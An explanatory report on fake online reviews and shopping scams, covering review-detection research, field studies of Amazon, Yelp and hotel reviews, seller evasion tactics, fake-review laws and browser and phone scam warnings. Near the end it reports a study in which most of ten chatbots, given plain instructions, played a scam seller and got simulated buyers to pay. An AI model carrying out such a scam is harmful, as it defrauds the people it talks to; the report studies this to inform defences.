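Yao and colleagues proposed a detector trained on samples of the attacker's output. A small network can't store everything about the reviews it learned from, so the characters in its text follow slightly different patterns from those in human writing. They argued that removing these differences would require a network too large for most attackers to afford. That argument is weaker now because a seller can rent a far larger model cheaply.

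Two years later, fraudsters no longer needed to train their own network for each kind of business. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a method that gives a real review to GPT-2, a general language model, generates many variations and discards those with the wrong sentiment. Three public detectors of AI text were far from perfect at detecting the resulting reviews.

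Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, were more optimistic, concluding that "machines can fight machines". They used GPT-2 to write product reviews and combined these with real ones in a dataset of about 40,000 reviews from ten Amazon categories. Their classifier distinguished the real reviews from the generated ones almost perfectly, while human raters did much worse and often disagreed.

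This classifier had trained on reviews from the same generator used in the test, an advantage that a shopper's tool would rarely have. Salminen and colleagues report that it was also effective against fakes written by people. The value of that result depends on where those fakes came from, because commissioned reviews had proved a poor guide to the fake reviews on Yelp.

An attacker can also alter a genuine review while leaving most of it in place. Anirban Mukherjee (2024), in *Safeguarding Marketing Research*, had an AI model alter real reviews, for instance by adding a false complaint about the price. Standard detectors missed many of these. Pooling information across reviews helped, but not enough to filter out the false claims. Such fakes are especially hard for a text detector to catch because an actual customer supplied much of the vocabulary, tone and detail.

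### Why detectors fail on new data

A text classifier learns which words and patterns were more common in the fakes used to train it, which isn't the same as measuring honesty. Those patterns can be accidents of how the fakes were collected. In Ott and colleagues' experiment, the words "Chicago", "Hilton" and "my husband" counted as signs of deception, but they would be useless for judging reviews of headphones. Even hotel and restaurant reviews differ enough to cause problems, which is one reason *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) gives for training its models on a single collection of Yelp reviews.

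New generators cause a similar problem. A detector trained on GPT-2's output learns GPT-2's patterns, which differ from those of other models. An attacker can also change the output without switching models. In Yao and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature brought sentence structure and word choice closer to those of real reviews. A seller can ask a modern chatbot for shorter sentences, a bored tone or a few spelling mistakes.

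Platforms also differ in their rules on review length, the customers they attract and how much of a reviewer's history they show. Mukherjee and colleagues expected their behavioural measures to work on other sites, but only after adjustment for each one. For example, posting six reviews in a day might be unusual on a restaurant site but ordinary on a marketplace where people review a month's purchases at once.

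Many tests also use an artificial mix of fake and honest reviews. *Fact or Factitious?* describes a test set with 78,346 reviews of each kind, which left 451,906 others unused. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both an even mix and Yelp's actual mix. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was about 70 out of 100 with the even mix and about 32 with Yelp's.

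Sellers can change their fake reviews just by changing a prompt, so the developer of a user-side defender would need a steady supply of recent, reliably labelled fakes to keep it accurate. These would have to cover every kind of product and every popular language model. Marketplaces get some of them from their own investigations, but an outside developer mostly has to generate fakes or guess which reviews are fake.

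### People and chatbots as judges

A shopper with no special tool can read a review carefully or paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it's fake. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They took 25 reviews from Amazon's home and kitchen category and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25. To make the fakes convincing, they measured the length, punctuation, slang and errors of real Amazon reviews, then told the model to write casually, vary the length and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

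The researchers recruited 300 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to reflect the population's age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 288. Each person saw all 50 reviews with product information and marked each review as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the AI-generated reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so a review they called fake was almost as likely to be real as AI-generated.

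People who felt confident were no more accurate than the rest, and neither were people who knew language models well. Younger people did slightly better. Practice barely helped, since average accuracy levelled off at about 51.5% after 35 reviews.

Meng and colleagues then gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each. None was right more than half of the time, and the least accurate scored 36%. On average, the models labelled about 17% of the real reviews fake and 9% of the AI-generated ones. Grok-3 labelled every review real. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, labelled them fake once in 75 attempts. The models' average stated confidence was 86%.

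People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted praise, so the higher a review's star rating, the more often they called it fake, whether a person or an AI had written it. This made them better at spotting AI-generated reviews with five stars and worse at spotting those with one or two, which a seller could exploit to damage a competitor. The models tended to classify long, detailed reviews as real. This made them more accurate on genuine reviews but less accurate on fakes, which are easy to lengthen.

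These results come from only 50 reviews, one product category and one generator. With 288 participants, the average is precise for those 50 reviews, but not for reviews in general. Researchers who had studied real reviews closely produced the fakes, so a careless seller's fakes might be easier to spot. Nobody saw the reviewers' histories, which had been the most useful evidence in the Yelp study.

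The seven models had no training for this task and date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. A detector trained on labelled examples might have done much better. It might have used review length, for instance, since the AI-generated reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36, although a few very long fakes may explain that difference. Meng and colleagues mention Salminen and colleagues' classifier as a success for this approach, but also cite studies suggesting that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

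### Honest reviewers who get flagged

Some honest reviewers are more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Suppose a page has 1,000 reviews. Sellers generated 100 of them with AI, and 900 come from honest buyers, 90 of whom asked a chatbot to correct their English. A detector that recognised AI text perfectly would flag 190 reviews, 90 of them honest. Its precision as a fake review detector would be only 53%. Its false positive rate would be 10% overall, but 100% for the honest buyers who had used a chatbot.

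People who write in a second language without help face a different risk. Detectors often rely on features such as word length, sentence length and repetition, all of which are among the 77 that Yao and colleagues used. An honest reviewer with a limited vocabulary may use short words and stock phrases. If the training data contains few honest reviews by such people, the detector may treat their style as a sign of fraud.

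Buyers who correct the English in their reviews may not make them look more genuine. In Meng and colleagues' test, the models recognised real reviews more easily when the reviews contained more mistakes. This is weak evidence because the test included only 25 real reviews, but it fits the common belief that typos are a sign of human writing. Correcting a review removes that sign, and sellers can ask a chatbot to add typos to fake reviews.

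The size of this problem for shopping reviews is uncertain. The Ott, Mukherjee and Meng studies did not report error rates separately for native and non-native writers. A company that sells a review grader could collect reviews from verified buyers with different first languages and publish the false positive rate for each group. It should include buyers who used AI for help, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for them is very high.

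### What a defender can do with text alone

A user-side agent that analyses only text can remove adverts, irrelevant posts and copied reviews with few mistakes. It can also catch some careless fakes, including text from a language model it was trained to recognise. This is useful because many fraudsters are careless, but the benefit lasts only until sellers change their methods.

The text of a review can't show whether the reviewer ever owned the product. A fluent, specific and plausible review might come from a satisfied buyer, a paid writer or a chatbot working from the product description. There is a theoretical limit on detection when honest and fake reviews are this similar. AI companies can add hidden statistical patterns, called watermarks, to their models' output, but Meng and colleagues note that current versions don't work on texts as short as reviews.

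The best use of such weak evidence is to adjust how much each review counts. Jindal and Liu suggested using a model's probabilities to weight reviews when summarising opinions, without deciding whether any particular review is spam. If a review has a 60% chance of being fake, the tool could count it as 0.4 of a review when recalculating the average. An honest review that looks suspicious would still count, but less. This requires realistic probabilities, and a model trained on data in which artificially half the reviews are fake will give probabilities that are much too high unless its makers correct for the actual share of fake reviews.

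The Yelp results suggest that a defender has better evidence when it can also read public profiles. But it can't confirm a purchase unless the marketplace shares that information. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are open to industrial-scale fraud.

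## Review filters and fake review markets in the field

### Hotels on two travel sites

If a site accepts reviews only from people who paid for the product, fake reviews should cost more to post. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier tested this in *Promotional Reviews* (2014) by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could post a hotel review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia required reviewers to have booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months, so a hotelier who wanted to post a fake had to pay for a room by card.

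The researchers compared hotels' ratings across two sites without judging any individual review. For each of 2,931 hotels, they subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. A gap alone proves little, because the two sites may attract different travellers, so they checked whether the gap was wider where someone had more reason to post fake reviews. They expected small owners of independent hotels to post the most, because a company with many hotels has more reputation to lose if caught.

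Suppose a hotel next door to a small independent hotel has 28% low ratings on TripAdvisor and 22% on Expedia, while a hotel with no neighbours has 23% and 21%. The gaps between the two sites are 6 and 2 points, and the 4-point difference between those gaps is the estimate of sabotage.

In Mayzlin and colleagues' data, the average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars. They estimated that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, and that independent hotels with small owners had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

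The estimate for positive reviews is weaker, since TripAdvisor's users may like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. Adjusting for the hotels' other characteristics roughly halved the effects of ownership on five-star reviews. The estimate for negative reviews held up better, and it's hard to see why the users of two sites would disagree about a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

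The drawback of verification was that Expedia had far fewer reviews than TripAdvisor, and honest guests who booked by phone couldn't post there. The researchers suggest that detectors could consider hotel ownership, since it is much harder to change than a review's wording. But this would also cast more suspicion on every honest small hotelier.

### Restaurants on Yelp

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examines which restaurants cheat and when, using reviews that Yelp's filter marked as suspicious as a proxy for fakes. The filter marked about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these were more extreme than the rest, in both directions. A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious reviews when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, had fewer suspicious reviews. When a restaurant faced more competition, it became more likely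 to receive suspicious unfavourable reviews.

The filter's mistakes carry over into this method's results. If Yelp's filter tends to flag reviews from new accounts, and a new restaurant's first fans open accounts just to praise it, the same pattern could appear without any fraud. Luca and Zervas therefore also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy fake reviews, and that evidence supported their main results.

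### Inside the Amazon review market

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had better evidence in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2022), because they could watch sellers recruit reviewers. They searched Facebook for "Amazon Review" and found private groups where sellers offered refunds in return for five-star reviews. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day, although many people probably belonged to several groups.

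A seller posted a photo of the product. A member bought it on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts more or less at random and found the products on Amazon, giving a sample of about 1,500 products. Half had been on sale for more than five months, and sellers began recruiting reviewers in the first week for only 17. The products' average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for products on the same search pages. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

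He and colleagues worked out how many extra sales a fake review must generate to pay for itself. Let P be the price, m the share of the price left after production costs, c the marketplace's commission, t the sales tax and F the PayPal fee. If the seller pays the reviewer nothing extra:

cost of one fake review = P(1 − m + t + F + c)

profit on one honest sale = P(m − c)

The seller breaks even when the number of extra sales from a fake review equals the cost of the review divided by the profit on an honest sale. The paper uses a sales tax of 6.56% and a PayPal fee of 2.9%. For $80 headphones that cost $28 to make, with a 15% commission, a fake review costs about $48 and an honest sale earns $40, so the seller needs 1.2 extra sales. For a better pair that costs $56 to make and sells for the same price, the seller needs 6.3. The incentive to buy fake reviews is therefore strongest for products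 that are cheap to make and sell at high prices.

After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars but began to fall after two weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week and fell again once recruiting stopped. The products' higher search ranking lasted much longer and had reversed little two months after the campaign.

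Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during these campaigns, so fake reviews may not explain all of the extra sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers around that time, and the review counts for those products hardly grew. They compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times.

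On Amazon, a lower sales rank number means better sales. Relative to the 74 unlucky products, the other products' rank numbers fell by about 31%. The paper gives 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a 31% fall. The researchers found no such difference when they repeated the analysis with pretend purges four weeks earlier and four weeks later.

Still, the comparison group had only 74 products. These were older and had more reviews than the others, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching similar products. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The method removes the effect of shocks that hit all products equally, but not of shifts in demand from one kind of product to another.

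The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews hurt buyers, though in theory they can help if better firms post more of them. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, and average ratings ended up lower than before the buying began. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended. Some customers who left these ratings may have wanted to pull down an inflated average, but that also suggests they had expected a better product.

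### Accurate but late deletion

Amazon eventually deleted an average of 43% of the reviews on these products. The deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, compared with 4.24 for those that stayed. They were also longer and had more photos, and 98% were verified purchases. Amazon was therefore catching reviews that would have looked trustworthy to a shopper.

The 43% isn't Amazon's recall, because nobody outside the trade knows how many of the products' reviews were fake. The researchers also couldn't see reviews that Amazon had blocked before publication.

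The bigger problem was delay. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A seller who needs 1.2 extra sales to break even on a review can usually get them in 53 days. Faster deletion would have protected more shoppers even if Amazon had caught the same number of fakes.

Product pages don't show these deletions, but the researchers detected them by repeatedly saving the reviews. A user-side tool that did the same could warn buyers that many of a product's earlier reviews had disappeared. The warning would come too late for early buyers, and it would sometimes hurt sellers whose honest reviews Amazon had deleted by mistake.

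### Finding sellers through their reviewers

Sellers who buy reviews have to draw on people willing to sell them, a much smaller group than the millions of customers who review ordinary products, so products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to look for products with bought reviews instead of individual fake reviews.

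They started with the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products, and built a network linking any two products that shared a reviewer. For each product they calculated, among other things, a clustering coefficient, which measures how often a product's neighbours also share reviewers with each other. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

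The table shows results for different kinds of evidence. The false positive rates follow from the published figures. The last column assumes that 5% of products have bought reviews, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Evidence | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 5% buy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 21% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% | 22% |
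| Words in the reviews | 56% | 7% | 29% |
| All of these, plus images | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Measured across all thresholds, shared reviewers were the best single kind of evidence, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for wording. The paper recommends using shared reviewers on platforms that want to avoid false positives, but at the thresholds used in the table, wording produced less than half as many false positives. Some of the competing products counted as false positives may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers weren't watching.

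Even so, at a 5% base rate, most warnings would be wrong if a shopping tool warned about every flagged product. He et al. argue against automatically banning flagged sellers for a similar reason, and because bans would tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals. They prefer to move suspect products down the search results, which removes the profit from fake reviews and does less harm when the detector is wrong.

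The team also tried the method without labels on 11 million Amazon reviews of about 65,000 home and kitchen products. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups with similar features. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers of reviews. However, the earlier classifier had identified those suspects partly from the same network features, so the result is not independent proof that the method works.

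A user-side tool could in principle do the same, because the researchers built their network from public reviews, without payment records or device data. A browser extension that reads only the page in front of the shopper could not, because the signal comes from who reviewed dozens of other products. The tool's maker would have to collect reviews from much of the marketplace and keep them up to date. A marketplace can prevent that by limiting automated access or hiding reviewers' identities.

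New products are also a problem. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) points out that products appear and disappear every day, and that organised groups can dominate a product's first reviews. A map of reviewers made last month has no data on headphones that went on sale on Monday. The marketplace has the same problem, but it can also use links between reviewers that outsiders can't see, such as shared payment cards, and act before the reviews appear.

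Sellers could weaken the signal by using each reviewer only once, but they would then have to recruit many more people.

### How sellers have adapted

Sellers who bought reviews through Facebook already had several ways around Amazon's defences. He and colleagues report that sellers avoided giving reviewers a direct link to the product, because Amazon's algorithms might detect it, and told them to search for it by keyword instead. Sellers also asked reviewers to wait ten days after buying before posting, and accepted only people in the United States with a history of reviews. Paying people with established accounts meant that sellers didn't need to build up their own.

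Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write. In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleged that one provider had sold fake review services to about 100 businesses (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). The provider allegedly used AI-generated reviews and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings. It also allegedly recruited reviewers on the messaging app Telegram, which suggests that AI had not removed the need for people with accounts.

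Sellers can also mislead shoppers without fake text by hijacking a listing, which means attaching a new product to an older product's page so that it inherits the older one's reviews. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required the supplement maker Bountiful to pay $600,000 over a version of this, in which it merged new products on Amazon with established ones so that the new products displayed the old ones' ratings. A detector that checked each review for honesty would miss this, but a shopper's tool could flag reviews that describe a different product, such as reviews of a phone case on a page selling headphones.

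| Defence | How sellers get around it |
|---|---|
| Requiring or rewarding a verified purchase | Refund real buyers after they post five stars |
| Tracking how reviewers reach a product | Have them search by keyword |
| Looking for suspicious timing | Ask them to wait ten days |
| Distrusting new accounts | Recruit people with a review history |
| Filtering short or careless reviews | Ask for long reviews with photos |
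| Closing Facebook groups | Open new ones |
| Looking for copied text | Generate fresh text with AI |
| Checking new reviews for fraud | Take over a listing that already has good reviews |

He et al. state a motive for the keyword searches and for the long reviews with photos, which were meant to look authentic. Most of the other pairings are inferences from what each tactic achieves. Most of the tactics were already in use when the study began, so the data can't show how quickly sellers adopted them. Osborne's *Five Stars Only* (2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, concludes that in more recent years review brokers have kept up with tougher detection.

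Defences also change which kinds of fraud are profitable. On TripAdvisor, hoteliers could post fake negative reviews of a neighbouring hotel for free. On Amazon, a fake negative review with a verified-purchase badge requires buying the rival's product at full price, and He and colleagues saw no seller in the groups ask for one. Purchase checks may therefore have deterred fake negative reviews of rivals more than fake positive reviews of sellers' own products.

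### How many reviews AI writes

The best-known estimates of AI-generated reviews come from companies that make detectors. In December 2024 the Transparency Company, which makes software for finding fake reviews, judged nearly 14% of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services likely to be fake, and 2.3 million, or about 3%, to be partly or wholly AI-generated. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI writing, ran it on almost 30,000 reviews of about 500 best-selling Amazon products and also classed about 3% as AI-generated. Both companies relied on their own detectors and benefit when people worry about the problem.

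When the true share is small, the result depends heavily on the detector's errors. If a is the true share of AI-generated reviews, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate:

share flagged = ar + (1 − a)f

Suppose a detector flags 3% of reviews as AI-generated. If its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%, the true share is about 2.2%. If its recall is only 50% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, the true share is about 5.8%. With a false positive rate of 3%, it would flag 3% of reviews even on a site with no AI-generated ones. Recall is especially uncertain because a detector misses text from models it doesn't recognise, and language models have improved a great deal since these estimates were made.

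None of this gives the share of reviews that are fake. By the Transparency Company's own figures, 1,000 typical reviews would include 140 fakes and about 30 written with AI help. Even if all 30 were fake, people would have written the other 110 fakes without AI. Some of the 30 may come from honest customers who asked a chatbot to correct their grammar. A "verified purchase" badge doesn't prove that a review is genuine, because both honest buyers and refunded ones can have it.

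The older field studies don't provide a reliable base rate either. The 16% figure for Yelp is the share of reviews that one filter flagged as suspicious. The 43% figure for Amazon covers only products whose sellers were caught recruiting reviewers, and these are bound to have far more fakes than average. The number of fakes a shopping tool claims to find depends mostly on the threshold it uses to call a review fake.

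### Honest reviewers and businesses

The field studies do not include a count of the honest reviews that filters removed. Counting them would require knowing which filtered reviewers were honest, and platforms rarely let outsiders check. If a fifth of the restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered were honest, for instance, the filter would have hidden about three honest reviews for every hundred submitted.

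Such mistakes affect small businesses most. A new café might have five honest reviews, four with five stars and one with one star, for an average of 4.2. If two of the happy customers opened Yelp accounts just to write about it and the filter hides their reviews, the average falls to 3.7, whereas losing two reviews would barely change the average of a café with 500.

On Amazon, the deleted reviews were on average longer and more enthusiastic than those that stayed, and had more photos. Most of the deleted reviews may well have been fake, but an honest customer who loves a product might write the same kind of review.

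A filter that is too lenient also hurts honest businesses. Osborne notes that they lose ground to rivals who buy praise and may feel pressure to buy it too.

A person whose review disappears from a marketplace can notice and complain, perhaps with proof of purchase. But if a user-side tool such as a browser extension discounts the review on other people's screens, neither the reviewer nor the seller is likely to find out. The tool's maker would need to publish its decisions and accept appeals to give them a similar chance to object.

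### Laws against fake reviews

The FTC's 2024 rule on consumer reviews covers six practices:

- fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones
- payment for reviews that must be positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
- supposedly independent review sites that the company itself controls
- suppression of negative reviews
- fake followers and other fake signs of influence on social media

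Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the trade publication Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026).

Penalties that large could deter fraud even if regulators caught very few fakes. Take a fake review that costs $1 and earns $15 if it survives. If each fake counted as one violation and the seller paid the maximum, the FTC would need to catch only about one in 3,800 to make faking unprofitable. The deterrent works only if the FTC can collect the penalties. He et al. found US trademark records for about 70% of the products in their sample, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

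Deceptive reviews also appear in wider fraud cases. In October 2026 a federal court halted a company that the FTC accuses of defrauding sextortion victims, with deceptive reviews among the allegations. The central claim was that the company falsely promised to help the victims, so the case provides little evidence of how well the rule deters ordinary sellers.

Britain banned several review practices in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. These include posting fake reviews and failing to label paid ones clearly, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Businesses that publish reviews must also have systems to detect misleading ones, investigate them and remove them where appropriate. The law therefore puts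 pressure on the platform as well as the seller, which matters when the seller is abroad.

By the end of March 2026, the CMA had opened five investigations. Gordons LLP's *Five Companies Under CMA Investigation* (2026) lists what the regulator wants to know:

- whether one-star reviews handled by the review company Feefo failed to appear on the car sales site Autotrader or count towards its ratings
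- whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews
- whether the food delivery company Just Eat's rating system inflated some scores
- whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered discounts for five-star reviews

None of these questions concerns AI-generated text. If the suspicions about Autotrader and Feefo are correct, the missing reviews could have come from real, dissatisfied customers. A tool that detects only fake reviews would not reveal that honest ones were missing.

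The CMA had expected to give an update on the five cases in September, according to Taylor Wessing. In mid-October, Cochrane (2026) wrote for the CMA in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five were continuing and promised an update "in the coming months". The CMA had moved faster on pricing, settling seven of the eight cases it opened in November 2025. In earlier work on reviews, it had also obtained undertakings from Amazon and Google, according to its *Fake and misleading reviews*.

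Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The investigation was still open in late October 2026, and the Bureau had made no finding against the company.

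## Scam warnings on phones and in browsers

Most online shoppers already have a user-side defence, because browsers and phones come with built-in scam warnings. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) reports that browsers that check sites with Google's or Microsoft's protection service account for about 93% of browser use. The warnings matter most outside the big marketplaces, where no platform screens unknown shops, such as one selling $80 headphones for $39.

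### How a browser warning works

When the shopper clicks on the advert for the $39 headphones, the browser compares the shop's address with a blocklist, a list of sites already known to be dangerous. Google's Safe Browsing and Microsoft's SmartScreen both provide this check. A browser can check the list without revealing the full address by sending only part of a code calculated from the address. If the address is on the list, the browser covers the page with a warning that the shopper has to click through to continue.

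A blocklist is no help until someone has found the site. In May 2025 Google added a second check to Chrome for tech support scams, in which a page claims that the computer has a virus and urges the user to pay for help. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe four steps:

1. A page does something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that locks the keyboard.
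2. Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small language model on the device, and asks it questions such as what the page is for.
3. Chrome sends the answers to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site and makes the final decision.
4. If the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a full-page warning.

Chrome sends these answers only for people who have switched on Enhanced Protection mode. Everyone else benefits later, when Google adds the newly discovered sites to its blocklist.

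When a page fills the whole screen in Microsoft's Edge browser, a model on the computer compares the page's appearance, rather than its text, with thousands of sample scams, according to *Stand up to scareware with scareware blocker*. Edge can then warn the user without waiting for SmartScreen.

### What the model on the device adds

Bawa and colleagues report that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers often arrive too late. A site can also show crawlers a harmless page and show the scam only to real people. A model on the shopper's device processes the same page the shopper sees, at the same time.

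*Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) gives an example of the delay. In one scam that impersonated the police, 30% of the targeted users had seen the page before the first user reported it. When the scam returned on a new site, SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5% of its targets. These are Microsoft's own figures for a single scam.

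Neither design is suited to detecting a fake shop, which has no reason to lock the keyboard or fill the screen. Its pages look like an honest shop's because the fraudster copied them from one. Bawa and colleagues planned to extend Chrome's check to fake parcel-tracking and unpaid-toll pages, which are closer to shopping but are not shops.

Fake shops also last much longer than ten minutes. The testing lab AV-Comparatives collected 500 of them for a test in June 2024, and 189 were still online that November, according to its *Fake-Shops Detection Test November 2024*. For the $39 headphones, speed may therefore matter less than recognising that the shop is fake.

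### Warnings about messages and calls

Fraudsters also reach shoppers by text and telephone, such as with a message about a parcel or a call about a refund. Android's Scam Detection looks for suspicious patterns in these conversations. Users have to switch it on for calls, and the phone then beeps at the start and during the call so that both people know it is running. It never runs on calls with the user's contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. heise's *Android uses AI to check Google Messages and calls for possible fraud* reports that the phone sounds a warning and vibrates if, for example, the caller starts talking about payments.

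Users have to place a lot of trust in a tool that listens to their calls and scans their private messages. The table shows what data the companies say leaves the device.

| Feature | What leaves the device | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's page check | The model's answers about the page | No |
| Edge's scareware blocker | No images | Yes, on most computers |
| Edge's scareware sensor | An alert about the suspicious page, without a screenshot | No, at its launch in November 2025 |
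| Scam Detection for messages | Nothing, unless the user reports a scam; then the sender's details and latest messages | Yes |
| Scam Detection for calls | No audio or transcript | No |
| Enhanced protection in Google Messages | Message content, encrypted, for analysis in the cloud | No |

The option in the last row, which Google announced in October 2026, moves the analysis off the phone. It uses larger Gemini models on Google's servers to assess conversations with unknown senders, and Google says that nobody, including its own staff, can access the data. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. When a caller claims to be from a participating bank, Android uses the bank's app to verify that the bank is calling, and ends the call if it isn't.

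Google describes Android's built-in scam protection as the best available. In support, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation by Leviathan Security Group. A similar evaluation a year earlier, which Google commissioned, compared the security features of four phones (Leviathan Security Group, *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment*). Such a comparison can show which phone has more protections, but not what share of scam calls a warning catches. No independent test appears to have measured the recall or the false positive rate of Android's call warnings.

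Tests of other detectors suggest that conversations are hard to judge. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested several general-purpose language models on mobile messages, and the worst false positive rate was 60.2%. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a purpose-built system, which wrongly flagged five of 76 honest conversations, or 6.6%. The system's developers had written these conversations to open the way a scam might. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. Most of the errors involved people who had texted a wrong number and kept chatting, which is also how some scams begin.

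### Fake shops and AI-run sellers

Fake shops make up a large part of reported online fraud. Kaur and colleagues collected reports that the public sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, between 12 July and 14 August 2026, and confirmed 1,551 scam websites of twelve kinds. Of these, 637 were online purchase scams and 203 sold counterfeits, together 54% of the total. People don't report every scam, so the true share could be different. The count also doesn't show how much money buyers lost or how many of the shops were built with AI's help.

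Some of these shops use a well-known brand's name. *ScamWorld* (2026) describes a case that began with the top sponsored result on Google. The advert led to a page that, after about a second, redirected the visitor to a fake store for the supermarket chain ALDI at an unrelated ".shop" address. The store displayed invented trust seals and a low-stock warning for a product that ALDI doesn't sell.

AI can also conduct the scam conversation itself. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten ordinary chatbots would run a scam common on second-hand marketplaces, in which the seller offers an item for free and the buyer pays only for delivery. The chatbots were given plain instructions that didn't try to get around their safeguards. Each held 120 conversations with simulated buyers who ranged from credulous to guarded. Eight of the ten played the seller in almost every conversation, and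 when they did, the buyer paid 73% of the time.

The buyers were the same AI models as the sellers, so the 73% is weak evidence of how often people would pay. The cost of running both sides of all the conversations, about 2.5 cents per payment, is more informative. Frauds that bring in a few dollars each used to be worthwhile only on a large scale, with paid staff to chat to the victims.

### How many fake shops browsers catch

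The newest independent measurement comes from Kaur and colleagues, who built an AI agent to find scam sites. The agent opens a site, lists claims to check, clicks through the pages, fills in forms with invented details and searches the web for the supposed company. On a site that offered a free backpack in the name of an American sports retailer, the agent found that the countdown restarted after reaching zero, and it could not trace the named "previous winners". It continued until the site asked for a credit card number.

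In October 2026 the researchers ran the agent on 552,809 websites with newly issued security certificates. It flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 as scams. They then visited each site repeatedly for a week with four protection tools to see whether a warning appeared. The table gives the share of sites blocked at the first check and within seven days. The median delay covers the online purchase scams that a tool missed at first and blocked later.

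| Tool | Online purchase scams (793) | Median delay | Counterfeit shops (244) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Enhanced Protection | 12.5%, then 26.7% | 96 hours | 11.5%, then 29.1% |
| Edge, SmartScreen | 11.2%, then 24.8% | 109 hours | 7.8%, then 20.1% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 12.4%, then 33.1% | 71 hours | 11.1%, then 34.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 14.8%, then 40.2% | 81 hours | 11.9%, then 37.7% |

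A shopper who reached one of these fake shops soon after it appeared would usually have seen no warning, even in Chrome's stronger mode. The later figures may overstate how well the browsers do, because the researchers reported every site to all four companies as soon as they found it. On the other hand, some sites may have had no real visitors at first, so nobody could have reported them. The test also couldn't count scam sites that the browsers blocked but the agent missed.

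The tools did much better against phishing sites, which imitate a login page to steal passwords. At the first check, at least one of the four tools blocked 61.2% of phishing sites, compared with 17.4% of the other sites. A site that takes payment for headphones and never sends them doesn't need a password, so it lacks the feature these tools are best at finding.

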